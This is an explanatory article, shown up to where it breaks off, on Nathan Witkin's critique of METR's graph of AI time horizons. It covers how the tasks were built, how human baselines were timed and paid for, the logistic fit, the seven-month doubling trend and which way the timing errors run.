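# Nathan Witkin's case against METR's long-task graph

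## How METR's graph is made

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. An agent is an AI model set up to act on a computer by itself, for example by running commands, editing files or looking things up. METR's stated aim is to learn whether the developers of such systems are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund most of its work. It has taken no funding from AI companies, but it uses a good deal of free access to their models.

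In March 2025 METR published a graph of how fast the abilities of AI models had grown since 2019. The graph drew wide attention. In January 2026 Transformer, an online publication about AI, published an essay by Nathan Witkin arguing that the graph's data are too flawed to show how fast AI is improving. The dispute is largely about how METR collected and combined its numbers.

Each point on the graph represents one AI model. The horizontal axis shows when the developer announced the model. The vertical axis shows the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate appears as a straight line. METR's points lie close to such a line. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time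 of the best models' horizons at around seven months.

METR measures AI in units of human time because the usual measure of progress, a benchmark, doesn't work over long periods. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, scored by how many a model solves. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, then improve until they solve nearly every problem, and after that its scores no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Nobody could use a benchmark to put a model from 2019 and a model from 2025 on the same scale. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the graph, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, that the project began with the wish for a single vertical axis that would hold over many years.

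Rein also gave a reason for choosing length over difficulty. By 2025 models could answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can answer, but they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR therefore wanted to factor out how much expertise a task needs and look at how long it takes someone who already has it. Rein's rough intuition was that this comes closer to counting the actions a task requires, though he called the matter "very much an open area". METR made a similar point in its announcement, where it said that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than performing any one of them.

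### The tasks

For the first version of the graph, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from three sets. (The paper appeared later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.)

| Task set | Number of tasks | Time they take people | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
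| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of office and programming work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine learning research |

One SWAA task is to choose, from four file names including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", the file most likely to contain a password. In an HCAST task rated at 56 minutes, the person or AI gets example files with data in an old format and a new one, and has to work out the conversion rules and write a short program that applies them. Another task, rated at eight hours, starts with a working tool for testing trading strategies on past data. The person or AI has to make it about thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor,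 without breaking any of its features.

METR uses "task" to mean one connected piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split up the problems and finish in an hour. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

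Each task has self-contained instructions, so a competent outsider can start without knowing a project's history, and a program scores the result. Nearly all the work can be done by typing text, because the AI models of the time were weak at handling images and screens. At least one person had completed each task, which rules out impossible ones.

METR added SWAA's very short, one-step tasks last, to extend the graph back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers had first tried the method on HCAST and RE-Bench alone, but the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and models from before 2023 could do almost none of them. The resulting graph covered two years and included only two models from 2023. In the revised paper, GPT-2 scored 40% on SWAA and GPT-3 scored 65%, while GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST. The first version of GPT-4 scored 98% on SWAA and 23% on HCAST, so the longer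 tasks had started to separate models by the time the one-step tasks became too easy to do so.

### Human times and AI attempts

METR next measured how long the tasks take people by timing skilled professionals, mostly outside contractors. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person making it a baseliner. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. If a task had several successful baselines, its length is the geometric mean of their times, which is the square root of the product for two times, the cube root for three, and so on. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein says METR chose the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others, and it did not want one slow attempt to dominate the figure. The calculation excludes failed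 attempts. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers used their own estimates of the length.

In RE-Bench, by contrast, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rated every task at eight hours. An AI succeeds at a task if it matches the average score of the people who worked on it for between seven and nine hours.

The AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Most models cannot do this unaided, because a language model only produces text. METR therefore wraps each one in a *scaffold*, a program that carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. The models had the same tools as the human baseliners. GPT-2 could take in too little text at once for the scaffold to work, so METR entered a zero for it on all of HCAST and RE-Bench. This seems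 safe enough, since the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero there, and METR found that leaving the zeros out made a negligible difference.

METR then scores each attempt as a success or failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For the rest, METR set a threshold at human level and counts anything below it as a failure. This matters most on RE-Bench, where an agent may make real progress on an eight-hour task and still fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon in the March 2025 results, passed 4% of its RE-Bench attempts, compared with 58% on HCAST and 100% on SWAA.

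METR also weights the tasks before fitting the curve. Both HCAST and SWAA contain *task families*, groups of similar tasks on which an AI tends to do well or badly throughout. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes. To keep big families from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. Nine crossword tasks would then count as much as three unrelated tasks.

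### The success curve

The time a task takes humans predicted well whether AI models could do it. A task's success rate, averaged over all the models, fell steadily as the logarithm of its length rose, and length accounted for about 83% of the variation in those averages. METR said in its announcement that models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours.

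To turn this pattern into a single number for each model, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a given task, and *t* is how long that task takes a human. For each model, the fitting procedure finds *h*, the model's 50% time horizon, and β (beta), which sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so *x* is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

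Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, and use logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of a task's length adds 1 to log *t*. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon. The difference of the logarithms is 2, multiplying by β gives 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, which gives σ(−1.2), or about 0.23. The same sum for other lengths produces this:

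| Length of task for people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

This imaginary model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, but never reaches zero. The model still has a one-in-seven chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The table also gives the model's *80% time horizon*, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. It is about 12 minutes, a fifth of the one-hour 50% horizon. It can be calculated by solving the formula for *t* with *p* set to 0.8. The odds of success are then four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon.

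So the distance between the two horizons depends on β alone, and it is larger when the curve is flatter. A β of 0.6 is realistic. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis of the first version's data, lists METR's fitted slopes for two models from late 2025 as 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.40 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With these slopes, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about an eleventh for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the first task suite, so its 80% horizon works out to less than half an hour.

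Both figures come from the same curve, which is defined by two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, one of the two leaders of the original project, points out in a METR note of January 2026 that the 80% horizon can therefore go down when a model gets better at the hardest tasks and stays the same on the others, because this flattens the fitted curve.

METR adapted the formula from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that designers of school and aptitude tests use to estimate how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are. The standard version estimates both from the same table of right and wrong answers. METR fixes the difficulty of each task beforehand, as the logarithm of the human time, and estimates only the AI's ability. This has the advantage that one model's horizon does not depend on which other models METR tested. It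 also gives the result directly in minutes and hours, where the usual methods give an abstract score.

### The trend line

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

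In the March 2025 version of the paper, which covered 13 models, the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 171 to 249 days. The revised version, which adds OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, gives 207 days and an interval from 166 to 240. Both doubling times round to seven months. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random redraws of the data. In the revised version, GPT-2 is at the bottom left of the graph with a horizon of two seconds, and o3 is at the top right with 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings, in a little over six years.

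Most of the points for 2024 and early 2025 lie above the line. The researchers say growth may have sped up, but warn that there are too few models to be sure. They also tried fitting a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. Both fitted the points poorly, while the exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation.

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% lowers the whole line but barely changes its slope. In the March version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Across models, the revised paper reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and double every 204 days. A factor of five is a little over two doublings, so at that pace a model would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about sixteen months after an earlier model reached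 it at 50%.

METR mainly wanted to measure the slope. In his January 2026 note, Kwa wrote that the most important numbers to estimate were the long-run doubling rate and the date when the line would reach a working month of 167 hours, ahead of the exact horizon of any model. The March paper put that date between late 2028 and early 2031, if the trend continued. A tenfold increase is a little more than three doublings, so if every horizon on the graph were ten times too long, the line would reach any given length only about two years later. An error in the doubling time matters far more, because its effect grows with every year of the forecast.

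METR has kept adding models to the graph. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR 2026). The first version is now called Time Horizon 1.0.

### How to read a horizon

The two hours in "a two-hour time horizon" are the time human baseliners take on the tasks, not the time the AI can work before it breaks down. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current graph, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they have less to look up.

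An AI with a two-hour horizon is expected to fail about half the time on two-hour tasks, and its failures tend to be concentrated in certain tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded at about a third every time, failed at about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. For any particular task, the 50% therefore largely reflects uncertainty about which of these groups the task belongs to, and trying again will often not help.

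The reliability needed depends on the task. If checking an answer is quick, a tool that fails half the time may still be useful. Other tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, would need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them made sense, according to Kwa's note. METR does not publish horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, nearly all of them free of faults, because even a perfect model would have a 99% horizon of zero if 2% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

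The people in the definition are *low-context* workers, meaning skilled outsiders who are new to the code or the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. A *high-context* worker, who has looked after the same code for years, might need a fraction of that time. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model's horizon on this graph applies to self-contained work in those fields.

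## What Witkin argues

Nathan Witkin first published the essay in Arachne, his Substack newsletter. In January 2026, Transformer published *Against the METR graph*, an edited version that also answers readers' objections to the original. According to a note at the end, METR had not commented on the arguments by publication. Witkin's criticisms concern Time Horizon 1.0.

### Who was using the graph

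Witkin picked this graph because so many people rely on it. One of his examples is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Another is Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wrote in 2025 that the benchmark was many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

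The graph's audience kept growing after the essay came out. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that in 2025 the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", and in 2026 it compared the graph to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. They also say the graph helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. In a Senate speech published on the government site GovInfo, the speaker cited METR for the claim that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and soon after mentioned the $670 billion that four AI companies were spending on data centers.

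There is less evidence about investors. Witkin says businesspeople share the graph on X, and Nguyen and Fithian presume, without giving evidence, that it has convinced many people of AI's future returns.

Forecasters depend on the graph most directly. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the 2026 update of the task suite, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Its author takes this pace as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be close, with a median estimate of three years. In February 2026, METR published a forecasting model by Thomas Kwa, who works there. The model has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032.

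Kwa's model is a simplified version of one by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If doublings get quicker over time, growth is *superexponential* and the line on METR's graph bends upward. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says there is a good argument that this will happen eventually, but little data on how strong the effect will be. The AI Futures model represents the effect with a parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company, from 2028 to 2050.

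A calculation much cruder than the AI Futures model shows why. Ten more doublings would take a five-hour horizon to about two and a half working years. If each doubling takes seven months, all ten take just under six years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to under four years, and if each takes 10% more, it rises to over nine. A forecaster could easily miss a 10% change from one doubling to the next in a few years of data. So using the graph this way requires the right growth rate and, preferably, knowing whether that rate is changing.

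### The argument step by step

Witkin's case can be set out as five premises:

1. METR's tasks are unlike the work that software engineers do.
2. Many of the tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorized in training.
3. The human times are unreliable, and probably much too long.
4. These faults affect some tasks more than others, so they distort the trend as well as the individual horizons.
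5. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human times.

He concludes that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark, and that people should give up on it and look for better information.

Witkin bases the claim about realism on METR's own account of what its tasks lack, such as other agents to deal with and heavy penalties for a single mistake. METR had scored its longer tasks for messiness, and the models did much worse on the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. This argument doesn't depend on how accurately METR timed the tasks, because it is about whether success on them carries over to a job.

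Witkin estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks on the graph have public solutions that models could have seen in training. A model that has memorized a solution may be unable to do similar work, so its success is weak evidence of its ability. He calls this problem minor compared with the problems in the human times.

Witkin's case rests mainly on problems with METR's human baselines. METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts, paid them by the hour, and often gave them work outside their specialty. It also got only a few completion times per task, which makes the estimate of each task's length noisy, though the error could go either way. Hourly pay and unfamiliar work, if they affect the times, should both make them too long. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes a baseliner five hours and a more specialized engineer one. Someone who reads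 that Claude Opus 4.5 can sometimes do "five-hour" tasks would then overestimate how much engineering labor it can replace.

One objection, which METR had made in its paper and readers of the Arachne version repeated, is that if every time is too long by the same factor, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. Suppose the best model's horizon is 4 minutes in one year and 64 minutes two years later. That is four doublings, or one every six months. If all the times are four times too long, the true horizons are 1 minute and 16 minutes, which is still four doublings.

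Witkin answers that the errors are not uniform. He expects specialists to save little time on very short tasks, which nobody can do much faster, and a lot on long ones. In the same example, suppose the 4-minute figure is correct but a specialist would need only 16 minutes for the 64-minute tasks. The horizon would then have doubled twice in two years, so the doubling time would be twelve months instead of six.

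This step is essential, because without it Witkin's criticism of the human times does not affect the growth rate. It is also the least complete part of his argument. He cites METR's finding that baseliners spent much of their time on short tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer as evidence that the times are inflated. But this fixed overhead adds proportionally more to a five-minute task than to a five-hour one, so removing it would make growth look faster. METR's trend is too steep only if expertise saves enough time on long tasks to outweigh this effect. Similarly, public solutions would make the trend too steep only if they helped later models more than earlier ones.

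The last premise concerns the shaded band around METR's trend line, which some readers took as proof that the result was solid. METR's bootstrap holds the human time for each task fixed, so the band leaves out uncertainty about those times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) describes the method the same way, so Witkin is right about this. Even without that uncertainty, the intervals for single models are wide. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

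Witkin goes further and says that METR could not calculate proper intervals for the human times, because the sample is biased and the same people did several tasks. The second reason is weak, since statisticians often deal with repeated measurements from one person, for example by resampling people instead of attempts. The bias is harder to fix. An interval calculated from METR's contacts would measure how much those contacts vary, but not how far they differ from other engineers.

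### The charge that METR misled readers

Witkin also accuses METR of misleading the public in its launch thread on X and in the summary at the top of its announcement. This could be true even if the data were good. The summary describes the metric as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and predicts that within a decade they will do a large fraction of the software tasks that now take humans days or weeks. Witkin objects to "can complete" because the standard is success half the time, to "length" because he thinks METR's times are spurious, and to "humans" because METR timed a small group drawn largely from its own contacts.

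Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the graph before Witkin did, in their 2025 piece *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praised the technical report as mostly responsible and the tasks as carefully made, but said that METR had left out the report's qualifications in its blog and tweets. They also noticed people on social media applying a result about software to every kind of thinking. Their main objection to the graph itself, unlike Witkin's, was that two equally reasonable sets of tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds or 20 minutes, so METR's figure of 4 minutes was arbitrary however well it had timed people.

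Some qualifications were dropped as the result was repeated. The sentence from the Senate speech omits both the 50% success rate and the restriction to software. The description of a podcast interview with METR's founder, *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, gives the 50% but opens by referring simply to "a task that would take an expert human an hour". Kwa himself wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. It is harder to say how much of this is METR's fault. The summary that Witkin quotes limits its prediction to software tasks, though it leaves out the success rate.

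### Three claims of different strength

Witkin moves between three claims that need different evidence.

Witkin's mildest claim is that the time horizons are too long. This is true if the workers an AI would replace do the tasks faster than the people METR timed, so it depends partly on which workers one has in mind. METR timed people with little context on the tasks, but an employer thinking of replacing someone with a lot of context needs to know how long that person takes. There are also errors in the other direction. Kwa says METR probably made the tasks look shorter than they are by leaving failed attempts out of the human times. Witkin's claim holds only if the errors that lengthen the horizons are larger than the errors that shorten them.

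A stronger claim is that nobody knows the growth rate. For this to be true, the errors must vary with the length of the task or the date of the model, be large compared with the more than three-thousandfold growth on the graph, and be hard to estimate. If experts shorten the long tasks by a known amount, METR can correct the doubling time, and the trend is slower but still known. Kwa accepts that single horizons are imprecise but, unlike Witkin, thinks that a range of several orders of magnitude is enough to show how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks.

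Witkin's strongest claim is that the graph should not change anyone's view at all. He made it in the comments under the essay on Transformer, where a reader objected to his line that the graph "cannot be saved". The reader thought the graph clearly contained some signal, so it should change people's views at least a little. Witkin replied that he did mean zero. He did not deny that there was a signal, but thought there was too much noise to make out its details. He made one exception for anyone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all. They could safely conclude that it was, though he didn't think anyone still doubted this. He told another reader that the graph was "decent evidence" of such improvement, but that he saw no way to work out from it how much or how fast AI was improving.

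Taken literally, a zero update is a lot to ask, because even a noisy measurement normally moves a careful reader a little. It would be justified only if the graph were just as likely to look the way it does if AI were improving slowly as if it were improving fast. Large errors in the human times would not be enough unless they could make slow progress look like a doubling every seven months. Witkin's exception also means that he accepts the direction of the line, so the disagreement is about its slope.

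A third reader agreed with much of the criticism but thought it missed what makes the graph interesting, which is that the points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This reader expected a better-timed set of tasks to show the same pattern. But the straight line is weaker support than it looks, because all the models attempt the same tasks. A mistake in a task's human time affects all of them together and needn't scatter the points, so the line can be straight even if the time axis is badly distorted. Still, the distortion would have to be quite particular to turn some other kind of growth into a straight line.

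The reader who had objected to the zero update suggested that Witkin could settle part of the dispute by writing down several predictions and asking METR or another group to test them. Witkin had in effect made one such prediction, that different people, paid differently, would finish the tasks faster. He said he would consider the suggestion but was busy and could make no promises.

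## How the human times were collected

Witkin's complaints about the human times mostly concern how METR timed people on HCAST. Rein and colleagues described the work in *HCAST: Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks* (2025), which Witkin quotes at some length. The typical recruit from METR's professional network had more than three years of experience or a degree from a top 100 world university. In all, 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each.

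Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful baselines for the graph. Their paper gives two totals for the attempts, 558 in the main text and about 460 in an appendix, so they kept either 51% or 62%. They left out failed attempts and any attempt with a problem, such as a baseliner using a forbidden AI tool. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and voices to catch cheating.

Witkin divides the 286 baselines among the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three per task, but 21 tasks have none, so the average for the rest is nearer three and a half. Long tasks have fewer baselines than short ones. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein explains that long tasks need rarer specialists and cost more, and that more of the people who try them fail. Money was a constraint, and a METR researcher, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), said that METR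 had spent over $150,000 on baselining and had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

With so few people per task, chance can affect the human times considerably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates this effect using tasks in the later Time Horizon 1.1 suite that several people had completed. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which METR approximated with the geometric mean of the attempts. If the errors are independent, the average of three baselines has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.8. Witkin expected the uncertainty to be "enormous", and for a single task it is large. But this calculation only compares METR's recruits with each other, so it can't show whether they were slower or faster as a group than other engineers.

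For the 21 tasks without a successful baseline, METR based its estimates on looser test runs and the times for similar tasks. In the later suite, about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four. The author of *Notes*, who contributed one task to HCAST, explains how one of them came about. Nobody completed the task under baseline conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had to hire. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest, but still dislikes a system that would have rewarded them for lying. METR's data also give the easy version of this task 18 hours and the hard version 10. (Dropping all the estimated tasks barely changed the forecast when the contributor reconstructed METR's analysis.)

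For the very short SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. Its usual setup adds anything from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. Three or four people did each task, and 236 of the 249 attempts succeeded. Witkin's objection to contractors on hourly pay doesn't apply to these tasks, although METR's own staff are an even narrower group than its contacts.

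### When it paid to go slowly

HCAST baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. METR based the bonuses on the average time all baseliners spent on the task. Anyone who completed the task received half their hourly rate for each hour of that average, and the fastest person also received the full rate for each of those hours.

Take someone on $75 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average. The bonus for success is $150, the bonus for being fastest is $300, and each extra hour of work earns $75. Here is what the person makes by succeeding without being the fastest, if the average stays at four hours:

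| Time taken | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $375 | $125 |
| 4 hours | $450 | $112.50 |
| 5 hours | $525 | $105 |
| 8 hours | $750 | $93.75 |

If a baseliner has nothing else to do that day, they want the highest total pay, which rises with every hour worked, so the speed bonus is the only reason to hurry. An extra hour earns $75 and puts the $300 bonus at risk, so slowing down raises expected pay if it lowers the chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. Someone who expects not to be fastest anyway risks nothing by slowing down. If three people are equally fast, each has a one-in-three chance of the bonus, which is worth $100 on average, the same as the pay for an extra hour and twenty minutes of work. Under these conditions, Witkin is right that the average baseliner gained by working slowly.

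The answer changes if METR has another task waiting. The person could then spend any wasted hour on the next task, which pays the same $75 an hour and has its own success bonus. Total pay per hour now matters most, and it falls the longer the person takes. If tasks average four hours and the person always succeeds, the success bonus adds $37.50 an hour, so each wasted hour costs them about that much. Working fast also gives them some chance of a speed bonus on each task.

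There is some evidence that baseliners had other tasks to go to. Kwa and colleagues say the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Rein describes the same "perverse incentive". Suppose a baseliner is stuck and thinks four more hours would give a 20% chance of success. Staying would earn $330 on average, made up of $300 in hourly pay and a fifth of the $150 bonus. Four hours on a new task with an 80% chance of success would earn $420 on average, so a baseliner who cares about money will quit.

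METR then discards the abandoned attempt. If the person had continued and succeeded, their time would probably have been one of the slower ones for that task. The pay scheme could therefore have made the recorded times too short as well as too long, but Witkin considers only whether it made them too long.

None of this proves that people hurried. Baseliners made only about four attempts each, so some may have run out of suitable tasks. A recording would reveal someone who left the desk for an hour, but probably not someone working at a relaxed pace. METR could settle the question by having two groups do the same tasks, paying one by the hour and the other a fixed fee per task. Given the noise METR measured, about 20 successful attempts in each group would usually detect a doubling of the times. Detecting a 25% increase would take about 190 in each group, which is more baselines than METR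 used for all of HCAST. The prediction that a reader on Transformer urged Witkin to have tested would therefore be fairly cheap to check only if the effect is large.

### Which way the errors run

Pay is only one of the things that could have distorted the times. METR and its critics have pointed out these others:

| Influence | Effect on the recorded times | Evidence on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Reading instructions and working out how to submit | Longer | 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes |
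| Recalling background knowledge | Longer | More than 25% of the time |
| Work outside the baseliner's specialty | Longer | None |
| No previous experience of the code or project | Longer | Large on METR's own code, probably smaller on HCAST |
| Testers who earn more for reporting more hours | Longer, on tasks with estimated times | One contributor's account |
| Random error | Longer, for the tasks with the longest recorded times | Attempts and estimates vary by a factor of three or four |
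| Discarding failed attempts | Shorter | Largest on long tasks, where fewer than half of attempts often succeed |
| Stopping most attempts at about eight hours | Shorter | None |
| Using the geometric mean | Shorter | An ordinary average would be about 25% higher, by METR's estimate |
| Recruiting unusually able people | Shorter than for an average engineer | None |

The table includes random error because a task can have one of the longest recorded times partly by chance. If METR timed every task again, the tasks now at the top of the list would come out shorter on average. Using the geometric mean is more a convention than a mistake, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted AI performance better than the ordinary average.

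The first two figures in the table come from 50 recordings that METR staff watched, noting how the baseliners spent their time. Witkin is probably right to count time spent working out how to submit an answer as inflation, since no employer would need it. The rest is less clear, because a programmer at work also has to read a description of the problem and look up things like how to do port forwarding (METR's example of what people had to remind themselves of). Even if none of this time should count, the effect is limited. If a quarter of the time is removed, the recorded length was a third too long. If three quarters is removed, it was four times as long as it should be, but METR saw shares that high only on tasks of a few minutes.

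Discarding failures could have a much bigger effect on long tasks. In an example from *Notes*, one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100, with every time in the range equally likely. If METR stops everyone after eight hours and averages only the successes, it will record about four hours for both. With no time limit, the geometric mean would be just under five hours for the first task and nearly 40 for the second. Counting the failures would have shown the difference, because 78% of people would finish the first task within eight hours and only 7% would finish the second.

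Kwa and colleagues had two reasons for leaving the failures out. They would have needed many more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task depends on the time people spend on it. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. Rein gives the example of a person who happens never to have used the one tool a task depends on. He thinks a success is stronger evidence, since it proves that somebody can do the task in that amount of time.

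*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, offers a middle way. It would treat a failure after five hours as evidence that the person needs more than five hours for the task. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after five. METR's method averages only the two successful times and gives about 2 hours 27 minutes. If the third person would have needed at least five hours, the geometric mean of all three is at least 3 hours 6 minutes. But this only works if the third person would have finished eventually. If they failed because they didn't know a tool, the five hours may have little to do with how long a suitable person needs.

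Counting only successes also affects what the times mean. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Rein that people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand might need a couple of minutes, and so might people who can solve a simple differential equation. Far fewer people can solve the equation, yet both tasks would get about the same length. METR chose to leave expertise out of the measure, so a task's length can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how hard most engineers would find it.

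METR has published seemingly opposite views on the overall direction of the errors in its human times. Its web page for the current graph says the times probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because baseliners know much less about the task than someone who does similar work in their job. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the times for the longest tasks are too short, because so many of the attempts failed. Both can be true, because the first view compares the baseliners with people who already know the job, while the second compares the successful baselines with all the attempts METR paid for. Nobody has combined all the influences into one correction, so the evidence on how METR ran its baselines can't show whether the times are too long or too short overall.

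### The baseliners' own horizon

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners by fitting the same kind of curve to their successes and failures. The result was about an hour and a half. The researchers would have expected around eight hours, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

Taken literally, the human figure means AI had already overtaken the baseliners by the time of the revised paper, in which o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes. METR rejects this reading because it thinks quick guesses, early exits and poorly matched tasks made the human figure artificially low. It discarded the failures for the same reasons. Its reviewers also saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

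*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates anyway. Its author objects to METR's usual measure because nobody has shown that people can complete half of all very long tasks, so it seems odd to require this of an AI before calling it human-level. The author instead compares each model with the baseliners at every task length. GPT-5 did better than the baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours and worse on longer ones, because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. At 16 hours, their curve still gives a 22% chance of success.

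This is a reasonable objection to treating 50% as a human standard, but METR's data are a poor substitute. Unlike the AI models, the baseliners had a motive to drop a task when they could earn more on another one, and dropping a task for that reason doesn't show that it was too hard.

The low success rate does support one of Witkin's complaints, however. The HCAST paper says that people at work mostly attempt tasks that they and their employer are very confident they can do, which was clearly not the baseliners' position. METR gives lack of expertise as one cause of the failures, so it can't easily assume that poor matching had no effect on the successful times. A mismatch bad enough to make some people fail probably slowed down some of those who succeeded.

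### A test on METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues ran one small test that directly compares contractors with people who know the code. They took five recent issues, which are reports of something to fix or add, from one of METR's internal code repositories. One described a plotting step that crashed because it couldn't find a file, and another asked for a change to how METR's bootstrap weights its data. METR's staff had to deal with these issues as part of their work, and no AI model could have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, for a total of six.

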